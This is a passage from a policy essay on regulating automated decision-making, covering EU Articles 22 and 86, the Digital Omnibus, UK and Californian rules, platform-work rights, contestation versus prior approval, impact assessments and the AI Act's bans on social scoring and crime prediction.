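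But Article 86 gives no right to have the decision reviewed or changed, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may understand its system as poorly as Rotterdam understood its fraud score. The EU has postponed the duties in Chapter III to December 2027. Article 86 is outside that chapter but relies on its classification of systems, so people probably cannot make much use of it before then.

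### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One part became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The other part, on data rules, has moved much more slowly (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission estimated that the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

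The data proposal rewrote Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing". Those conditions were the article's three existing exceptions, so the change was partly one of emphasis. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also opposed making automated decisions easier.

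The proposal's practical change was to let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with enough loan officers could then let software decide all its loans. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result, but they would have to invoke those rights themselves.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change to Article 22 from its first compromise text in February 2026, a move EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The looser reading of "necessary" returned in April, but in a less prominent place, a recital in the law's preamble. According to the Council's explanatory note to the second compromise, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Article 22 would keep "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", and the recital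 would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it.

The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this recital. It also provided that a deployer with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. Recitals do not bind as articles do, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so banks would have a strong new argument.

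This compromise has critics on the other side too. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, complains that the April version is practically the same as the current law and does nothing to prepare the law for fully automated decisions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues more generally that the Council cut the reform's binding text and expanded its recitals, leaving more power to the regulators who interpret them.

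The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the June draft is still the best guide to the Council's view of that article. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two can start negotiating only after that. Until they agree, the current Article 22 applies.

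### Britain, California and platform work

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. A deployer may now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, without needing a contract, consent or specific legal authority. In return, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

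In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and the deployer has to consider how far profiling produced the result. This is clearer than the GDPR's "solely", but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful. A broad definition could exempt many decisions from the safeguards.

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using the technology, explain its role on request and, in principle, let them opt out. An opt-out is unusual because people can use it before anything has gone wrong. But a business need not offer one if it provides an appeal to a qualified person with the authority to reverse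 the decision, so the business chooses whether people can refuse an automated decision in advance or only appeal it afterwards. The opt-out requirement also has exceptions for some hiring and work allocation systems.

The Californian rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Human involvement can therefore exempt a system, which it cannot do under the EU AI Act. The conditions are specific enough to test, and a recruiter who glances at a ranking would not meet them. The rules don't cover public agencies, so they do not help welfare claimants.

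The EU Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. It covers decisions that automated systems make or support. Workers can demand an explanation from a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. They can also demand written reasons if the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them. They or their representatives can then ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

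The directive is the strongest of these regimes for the people it covers. It avoids the dispute over "solely", sets a deadline and lets someone else complain on the worker's behalf. The deadline is especially useful to a courier, who earns nothing while their account is suspended. But the directive covers only one kind of work, so it gives none of these additional rights to a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software.

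The White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed that Americans be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate. It never had legal force, and the administration that published it left office in January 2025.

### Huq's case for a better machine

All these laws assume that access to a human is worth having. Aziz Huq disputes this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers several grounds for such a right: that humans decide more accurately, that those affected have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that automated decisions harm others. He finds that none supports a general right. Humans make many errors, often give poor reasons and also rely on generalisations. Machine decisions also involve human choices, since people choose the data and the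 goal.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 people given a 20 percent risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality as well. The broader sense is essential because, if a tenth of all borrowers default, a model that gives every borrower a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who should get a loan.

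The evidence on oversight supports much of this argument. When a system is more accurate than people, human revisions often make its results worse. Human review may also favour applicants who write persuasive letters, whether or not the system judged them wrongly.

But calibration is a property of many decisions taken together. The bank could refuse the woman whose file it merged with a debtor's even if its model were perfectly calibrated, and telling her that people with her score usually default would not help her. She also cannot check the calibration, because the bank holds the data. In practice, an auditor or regulator would have to enforce most of Huq's right on her behalf.

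### Kaminski and Urban's case for contestation

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual's right to challenge decisions made by AI. They accept that regulators should also examine whole systems, but argue that this does not replace a hearing for the person affected. Their model is due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. A hearing can correct errors, and it treats people as participants in decisions about their lives.

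They classify designs for such a right by how precise it is and whether it sets only a procedure or also a standard for who should win. The GDPR's right to contest is vague in both respects, with no deadline and no test for deciding a challenge. American law on credit card billing is much more specific. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, and it cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A cardholder can use this procedure without a lawyer. It works partly because billing errors are easy to define. It is harder to write an equally precise rule for a wrong judgement about someone's suitability for a job.

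Contesting a decision does not require a person to make the whole decision again, so the disagreement with Huq is smaller than it looks. In the case of the merged file, an employee only has to separate the records and rerun the software, which corrects the error without losing any of the model's accuracy. Human judgement becomes necessary when the applicant has a relevant fact that the software cannot take in, such as that her income fell during chemotherapy that has now ended. People are also most likely to improve on a system when they have information it lacks.

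Huq's argument counts against giving everyone a fresh human decision on the same evidence, but it has little force against a right to correct or add to that evidence. A deployer with a fixed budget would usually do better to fund reviewers who can investigate new facts than officials who re-read every file.

### How many mistakes contestation corrects

Even a well-designed right helps only those who use it. Suppose a bank refuses 4,800 applicants in a year, 800 of them wrongly. If 5 percent of those 800 contest the decision, there are 40 challenges, and if 70 percent of these succeed, the bank corrects 28 decisions. The other 772 people remain wrongly refused. In general, with *W* wrongful decisions, a share *q* of them contested and a share *s* of those challenges successful, the number corrected is

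*W* × *q* × *s*, here 800 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 28.

Challenges correct 28 of the bank's 800 wrongful refusals, or 3.5 percent. Better reviewers would help little, because only 40 people contest and the bank would correct only 40 refusals even if every challenge succeeded. Raising the share who contest from 5 to 50 percent, with the same success rate, would correct 280. But preventing errors is often easier than persuading ten times as many people to complain. A software change that avoided one in ten wrongful refusals would spare 80 people, nearly three times as many as the challenges help.

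The numbers are invented, but real ones can look similar. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refusals to authorise care by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed, so fewer than one in ten of all refusals were reversed. Not all of these decisions were automated, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The reversal rate can't be applied to them, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

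People may have sensible reasons not to contest a decision. Someone who stands to gain €300 and believes she has a 20 percent chance of success should spend no more than €60 worth of time and trouble on a challenge. If her real chance is 70 percent, she could justify spending up to €210 worth. Publishing success rates could therefore encourage more challenges at almost no cost, and so could explaining decisions well enough for people to judge whether they have a case. Neither helps much if the remedy comes too late, for example after someone else has bought the house the person wanted.

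The people who contest are unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of the 800 have the time, language skills and confidence to deal with a bank, and 9 percent of them contest, compared with 1 percent of the rest. There are still 40 challenges, but 36 come from the better-placed half. If success rates are equal, nine out of ten corrections go to the people who needed the least help. Welfare claimants and asylum seekers will often be in the half that rarely contests.

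A low number of successful challenges can also make a bad system look good. The bank in the example could truthfully report that it had reversed only 28 of 4,800 refusals, or 0.6 percent, although one refusal in six was wrong. A regulator would learn far more by having someone properly investigate a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants complained.

Several changes would make the remedy depend less on the individual. The deployer could delay a harmful decision until it has dealt with any challenge, as the American billing rules require for disputed charges. Organisations could bring complaints for people who would never complain themselves. The GDPR already lets non-profit bodies act for people who authorise them, and allows member states to let such bodies act without authorisation.

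The most useful change would be to require deployers to look for similar cases after a successful challenge. Suppose the 28 corrections reveal that the software merges the files of people who share a name, and a search finds the same fault in 200 of the other 772 cases. The bank would then correct 228 refusals instead of 28, and those 200 people would not have had to contest theirs. After losing at the tribunal, Robodebt's administrators corrected only the individual cases. Article 22 does not clearly require deployers to do more, because it gives each person a right to contest only their own decision.

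## Justification and approval before a system is used

Prior approval requires anyone who wants to sell or use an automated decision system to show first that it should be used. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since in most countries a city can start scoring welfare recipients unless someone shows that the score is unlawful. Contesting a decision, by contrast, requires the person it affects to notice that something went wrong and then argue the case.

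The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a trial finds that investigators with a fraud score detect 3 percentage points more fraud than those without it, with a margin of error of 6 points, so the score may help or do some harm. The city keeps the score if critics have to prove harm, but must run a larger trial first if it has to prove a benefit.

### An FDA for algorithms

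The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a similar federal agency for software. Developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would have to show that the algorithms are safe and effective for their intended use, and that satisfactory measures will prevent harmful misuse.

Requiring approval would be the agency's strongest power, and one it would rarely use. The agency would first sort algorithms into five types. Type 0 follows fixed instructions, Type 2 is a "black box" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, and Type 4 can repeatedly improve itself. Most algorithms would receive no scrutiny. For others, the agency could set testing standards or require disclosure, either to a few experts or to the public. Where it did require approval, it could attach conditions,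 such as allowing a driving system only on highways. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one for another purpose, could lead to legal penalties.

Tutt gives examples of the standards a developer might have to meet. For a hiring algorithm, the developer would have to show with 95 percent confidence that the applicants it favours do not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. For a self-driving car, the developer would have to show with the same confidence that it has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American traffic in 2012.

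The second standard is hard to meet. If a car's true rate is λ fatal accidents per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−λ*n*). At a rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5 percent after about 265 million miles, so the car must drive that far without a fatal accident to meet the standard. One fatal accident raises the requirement to about 420 million miles. No developer can drive that far on public roads before getting permission to use them, so in practice the agency would have to grant permission in stages.

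The proposal also has two gaps in its protection against algorithmic override. First, Robodebt's income averaging would have been Type 0 and escaped scrutiny, and it would probably fall outside the AI Act too. Complexity makes faults harder to find, but simple software can do just as much damage. Second, the sample standards deal with accidents, financial risk and discrimination, but not with explaining decisions to the people they affect. A bank's model could be accurate and treat every group alike while rejected applicants have no idea why they were turned down.

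The comparison with medicines is weakest on what the agency would be approving. A pill contains the same drug in every hospital, but the effects of a fraud score depend on how it is used. The score might do little harm in a city that uses it to offer people help with their forms, and a lot in one that suspends payments as soon as someone is flagged. A developer can test its model, but it cannot guarantee how every deployer will use it.

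### Licences and a presumption of unlawfulness

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, want the law to presume that a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They trace this idea to the EU's GDPR, which makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they handle personal data lawfully. They read the GDPR as making an algorithmic decision illegal unless the organisation behind it can justify it.

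They considered the AI Act, then still a draft, a "timid" version of the same approach. They thought its list of high-risk uses was too rigid, and it did not require fairness or make providers publish their justifications. They proposed publishing the justification, or a summary of it, and using it to reconsider the risks periodically. Licences could also need renewal, as driving licences do when drivers get older.

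A licence of this kind can depend on who wants to use the system and why, unlike the approval of a product for general sale. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research that found signs of Parkinson's disease in tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people using the search engine Bing. A healthcare provider might get a licence to use such a system for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people likely to become ill would be refused one and forbidden even to make the prediction.

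Malgieri and Pasquale are less clear about who would check the provider's evidence. In one place they write that the provider must "certify" that its system meets the requirements, and in another that a public authority would authorise the system after evaluating the justification. Certification alone would add little to the self-assessment the AI Act already allows. Authorisation would add much more, but the authority would need enough experts to question the evidence it receives. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could help fund the authority, as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA.

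They would begin with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, and might treat systems already in use as licensed. They recognise that a small company can also do serious harm, for example by scoring students, so they prefer lighter duties for small firms to a full exemption. Exempting existing systems would be a larger concession, because many of the fraud scores that most need justifying are already in use.

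One objection, specific to the United States, is that the constitution protects collecting and analysing information as speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare their proposed licence to a parade permit, which limits when and where people march without judging their message. The comparison works for rules that ignore the content of what a system produces, but less well for a ban on making a particular prediction about someone.

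The licensing proposal largely leaves the grounds for refusing a licence to later work. This matters most for the requirement that a system be "appropriate", the only requirement that clearly goes beyond technical quality. An authority could use it to reject an accurate system that should not be making a particular decision, or to reject almost anything the authority disliked.

### Green's institutional oversight

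Green found that most policies rely on human overseers without evidence that they can do the job. He proposes requiring a government agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify its plan in writing, then get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. His proposal covers only government decisions above some threshold of importance.

The written justification must first establish whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses cross what Green calls a red line. He includes facial recognition by the police because greater accuracy would not fix what is wrong with it. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with a higher standard when the stakes are higher. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if tests show it to be accurate and fair, the outcome it predicts can be measured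 properly, and outsiders can examine its code, data and development.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

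The second question is how people and the algorithm will work together. Green presumes that human oversight does not work, so the agency has to show that it does. Researchers would first test the arrangement on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency may go ahead only if these experiments suggest that decisions will improve and that people can provide the oversight expected of them. It must also plan how to monitor the arrangement afterwards. None of the existing policies Green surveyed required such experiments before use.

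Approval could work as it does in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's consent. Federal agencies could publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations.

### A welfare fraud score under Green's test

Suppose a city wants to introduce a fraud score like Rotterdam's. If it decides that nobody should be suspected because of their neighbourhood or the length of their last relationship, it must exclude those inputs, however well they predict fraud.

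The city then has to separate two decisions. Choosing whose file to check needs so little discretion that a lottery could do it, but deciding whether a missing payslip is fraud or an honest mistake needs a great deal. A trustworthy score might therefore help choose which files to check, but a plan to suspend payments automatically when someone scores highly should not be approved.

Evidence about the training data could be enough to reject the score before anyone runs an experiment. Rotterdam's model was trained on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, so its scores may reflect the officials' habits as well as signs of fraud. An agency that had to publicly describe each variable would also have had trouble defending the unexplained zeros for native language.

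The next test is to score a random sample of recipients and investigate all of them. The score fails if high scorers break the rules no more often than others, or if it flags honest people in one group much more often than honest people in another. A modest gain, like the 50 percent improvement on random selection in Rotterdam, might not be enough. If, for illustration, random checks found a breach in 20 percent of cases, checks guided by such a model would find one in 30 percent. Of 1,000 people investigated, 700 would still have done nothing wrong, compared with 800 under random selection. The score would also direct those investigations at the same sorts of people every year, while random selection would spread them evenly.

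Finally, the city has to test whether a "high risk" label influences its investigators' decisions. Two comparable groups of investigators could review the same 200 files, one with that label on every file and the other with no labels. Suppose the first group recommends cutting the benefit in 60 cases and the second in 40. Both groups saw the same evidence and the difference is too large to be a likely result of chance, so the label accounts for it. The plan would then fail in its current form. The city could try again with the scores hidden from investigators and the flagged files mixed with randomly chosen ones.

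A score that passed all these tests would then go to the council, which could still refuse it. Councillors might decide that the money would do more good if caseworkers looked for people who receive too little. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot came close to following the testing stage of this procedure, but not the council stage, because the council heard about it so late.

Green does not say how large an improvement is enough, and the agency would produce most of the evidence about its own project. Both are reasons to have outsiders read the report before anyone votes on it.

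### Impact assessments in law

The EU's closest counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out when they deploy systems listed in the AI Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do so. A private employer that uses AI to rank CVs does not have to carry one out.

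Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will organise human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its permission. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. The list does not require evidence that the system improves decisions or that its overseers catch errors. Rotterdam could have described its investigators' role accurately without finding out whether the score biased them.

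A good questionnaire could draw out some of this. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It is also looking for deployers to try the questionnaire on their own systems.

The GDPR comes slightly closer to prior approval. If a deployer's own data protection assessment shows a high risk that the deployer cannot reduce, the deployer must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing, and the authority can forbid it. But a deployer that concludes it has dealt with the risk does not have to consult the authority.

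Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sets stricter requirements for systems whose decisions have more serious effects. Federal departments answer a questionnaire about each system, and the score places it at one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, where effects are reversible and brief, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. Outside experts review systems at Level II and above, and a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The head of the department must approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV systems. These approvals are required before a system is used, but they come from within the government.

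A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for reducing risk gets a 15 percent deduction from its impact score. This would move a system with an initial score of 55 percent below 50 percent, from Level III to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a human decision. The deduction is questionable because good safeguards may make a wrong refusal less likely without making its effects on the applicant less serious.

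New York State's legislature passed a stricter law in 2024, the LOADinG Act. It would have required agencies to assess systems before use and every two years afterwards, to keep meaningful human review of important decisions, and to stop using any system an assessment found discriminatory. The governor signed it that December, but amendments in February 2025 turned it mainly into a disclosure law. Under the amended law, the state keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and agencies disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

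US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to meet these requirements and must stop using any system that falls short. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct its work, and limited pilot projects are exempt. A later administration can also withdraw the memorandum.

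### What happened to earlier duties

Evidence about compliance comes mostly from older and simpler duties, such as publishing a list of systems. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked 45 requirements that two executive orders and a statute had placed on the US federal government. They could verify from public information that the government had met fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published an inventory of their AI uses. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies' inventories gave complete information about every use.

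In Canada, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had counted 303 automated tools in government by April 2024. Departments had published only 18 impact assessments, so the public could read an assessment for very few of the tools. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because many of the tools were old, experimental or not used for decisions about people.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only after an independent bias audit, whose results they must publish. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers decide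 for themselves whether theirs do. This strongly supports the European Commission's view that human involvement should not take a system out of the high-risk category.

Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

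These figures are all counts of documents. They show that agencies often fail to do required assessments when nobody checks, but not whether the assessments they did write prevented any harm.

### The argument for prevention

The case for acting early starts from the claim that some harm is hard to reverse. Refunds could not undo the deaths that occurred during Robodebt. Tutt's main example is a medicine that an American company sold in 1937. The company had dissolved it in a poisonous chemical and had not tested it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the following year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale.

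But delay can do irreversible harm too. In 1960 the FDA held up the sedative thalidomide for about a year, during which doctors elsewhere discovered that it caused severe birth defects. But if the FDA had held up a lifesaving drug for as long, patients would have died waiting, and nobody could have named them. Delaying an AI system that finds cancers radiologists miss raises the same problem.

A simple calculation shows when a review is worth the wait. Let *p* be the share of proposed systems that are harmful, *H* the harm that each does per month, and *d* the number of months it would run before someone stopped it. Let *B* be the monthly benefit of a good system, *t* the length of the review in months, and *s* the share of harmful systems that the review catches. If the review costs little and rejects no good systems, it does more good than harm when

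*p* × *s* × *H* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *t*.

Suppose one system in ten is harmful, and a six-month review catches half of those. If a harmful system does as much harm each month as a good one does good, the review is worthwhile only if harmful systems would otherwise run for more than nine years. If a harmful system does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 22 months, or to about seven months if the review takes only two. Robodebt, by comparison, ran for roughly four years. This supports reviewing systems that can take away someone's income or liberty, but not every program that sorts an agency's post. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann traces the Act's controls before use to a similar pairing of precaution with proportionality. The formula adds up gains and losses to different people, and those who see autonomy as a claim against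 the majority will not accept that without limits.

Another premise is that victims seldom complain, so a harmful system can run for a long time. The two complaints in New York City and the low appeal rates for refused medical care are consistent with this. Malgieri and Pasquale add that companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

Reviewers often cannot foresee what will go wrong, which makes silence after the fact matter more. Tutt writes that it may be almost impossible to know in advance when and how a learning algorithm will fail, which counts both for and against his own proposal. Amsterdam's developers removed one bias in testing and found another in the pilot. The sensible response is to approve systems in steps, starting with a small trial whose results nobody acts on, and to give each approval an expiry date. A major update should also trigger a new review, since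 the agency would no longer be using the system it had tested.

The last premise is that systems become entrenched. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they report that many users who had come to depend on these systems suffered emotional distress. Regulators therefore risked hurting people whether they allowed the systems or banned them. Agencies also come to depend on systems once the caseworkers who used to make the decisions have left.

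But a system can become entrenched long before its first use, which can make the assessment a formality. Officials who have spent two years and most of a budget on a system are unlikely to decide against using it. Article 27 requires an assessment before deployment, which may be long after the deployer has signed the contract. The AI Now Institute warns that an FDA-style regime for AI could produce "check-box certification" and distract from the enforcement powers that authorities already have. An assessment is more likely to change something if the agency has to complete it before buying the system and states in advance which results would end the project.

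Even then, prevention depends on whoever reviews the assessment. Regulators can come to serve the industry they regulate, especially if they rely on its fees and hire its former employees. Large companies may also welcome an expensive licence that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Tutt concedes that a powerful central agency could be captured this way, but expects scattered authority to lead to incoherence and inaction. He adds that state legislatures are no safer from capture, and that two agencies with overlapping powers are harder to capture than one.

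This reply does not help much when the government approves its own systems, because ministers who want the savings have a reason to approve them without being lobbied. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet for approval left out income averaging. Green's requirement to publish the justification would have been a better safeguard than another approval step. A welfare lawyer who read that the department planned to divide a year's pay by 26 could have pointed out the problem without knowing anything about software.

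## Decisions reserved to people

Green would let an agency use a fraud score once the score had passed enough tests. A reserved decision, by contrast, is one that no system may make, however accurate. If a legislature reserves criminal sentencing to judges, a company cannot get permission to automate it by presenting better test results.

Reserving a decision to people is stricter than granting a right to review. Under Britain's new rules, a lender may use software to refuse a loan as long as the applicant can ask a person to review the refusal. If she never asks, the refusal stands. If the law reserved the decision to people, the software's output would have no effect until a person had decided, even if nobody complained. A reservation also differs from a ban, which applies to people as well as machines.

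As systems improve, reserving decisions to people does more harm to anyone who would have received a better decision from the machine. Each reason for reserving a decision therefore needs testing on a case where the machine is clearly better.

### Three grounds

Some decisions need to be made by a person who is responsible for them. A criminal sentence publicly condemns someone, who can reasonably expect whoever condemns them to have considered their case and to answer for the result. Software might pass sentences that are more consistent than judges', show no racial bias and lead to fewer new crimes. The officials who bought it could answer for choosing it, but they would not have considered each defendant's case.

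This reason for reserving decisions to people holds even though legislatures already fix some sentences in advance. English law requires life imprisonment for murder, but Parliament openly chose that rule, voters can demand its repeal, and a judge still decides the minimum term. Nobody chose a trained model's output in that sense. However, the reason applies only to acts whose meaning depends on who performs them. Speeding fines carry little condemnation, and few people mind that a camera starts the process.

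Leaving sentencing to a human judge would still harm some defendants, who would spend longer in prison than the better software would have recommended. A court could reduce that harm by treating the software's recommendation as a maximum that the judge may exceed only with written reasons.

A second ground is that the relationship is part of the service, as in therapy. Suppose a chatbot relieves depression more often than the average therapist and is available at any hour. A client who wants to talk to someone who has also lost a parent cannot get that from software. She has a strong claim to a human therapist, especially against an insurer that wants to replace hers with an app. Another client may just want to sleep again, and may find it easier to confess things to a machine. The value of the relationship doesn't justify forbidding him the chatbot, because how to treat his depression is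 his decision, and a reservation would override the judgement it was supposed to protect. The ground is stronger for children, who may not understand what they would be missing.

The third ground for reserving decisions to people is that some errors cannot be undone. On its own, this ground favours whichever decision-maker would make fewer such errors, which may be a machine. Suppose officials decide 10,000 deportation cases a year and wrongly send 50 people into danger, while a system would wrongly send 20. Reserving the decision to officials then causes 30 more irreparable mistakes a year.

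Irreversibility favours people only when the system's accuracy is uncertain. If there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that would raise the system's errors from 20 to 1,000, the expected number is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69, which is worse than the officials' 50. But the agency could try the system on 1,000 cases first and return to officials if it found the fault. The faulty system would make 100 errors in the trial and the officials would make 45 in the remaining cases, so the expected number falls to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 145, or about 26. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to introduce a system slowly, but a poor reason to reserve the decision to people permanently. The exception is when nobody can find out about the mistakes. For example, an agency may never learn what happened to the people it deported.

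### Social scoring and crime prediction

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including some forms of manipulation. Two of the bans concern judgements about people, and both have applied since 2 February 2025.

Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their "social behaviour or known, inferred or predicted personal ...". It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The law firm Stevens & Bolton, summarising the European Commission's guidelines, adds that data from a single moment are not enough and that the score must cause the treatment.

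A public or private housing agency that evicted tenants because software rated their social media posts poorly would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether Rotterdam's fraud score would. The city held much of the data for welfare purposes, so it arguably used the data in the same context, but searching someone's laundry partly because of the length of their last relationship looks disproportionate.

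Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover predictions about places or administrative offences, and that the whole Act excludes systems used only for national security.

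The Act's reason for this ban is that people should be judged on what they have done, and that reason would hold even if the predictions were excellent. It would apply equally to a police officer who suspected someone because of the same traits. The two bans therefore rule out certain grounds for a judgement more than they reserve the judgement to people, although the Act can enforce this only against software.

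The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole in the crime-prediction ban. The Commission's guidelines try to close it by requiring any additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful. A system that escapes the ban normally becomes high-risk, but the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. Until then, adding one substantial fact to a profile could exempt a system from the ban without making it subject to the high-risk duties.

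The ban may also fail to cover tools already in use. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. Tools like this usually inform a probation officer who also knows the facts of the offence, which is roughly what the exemption describes. Testing and privacy law are more likely than the ban to catch their faults.

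Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action. The timetable partly explains this. The Act's penalties became available in August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from August 2026, and countries were still choosing their authorities in May.

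Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). It enforces the ban on social scoring, while the Danish data protection authority enforces the ban on crime prediction. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in October, describes a test that concerned AI companies' laboratories rather than either ban. Companies may have quietly dropped banned products, but there seems to be no public evidence of how many did.

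### Refusals of medical care

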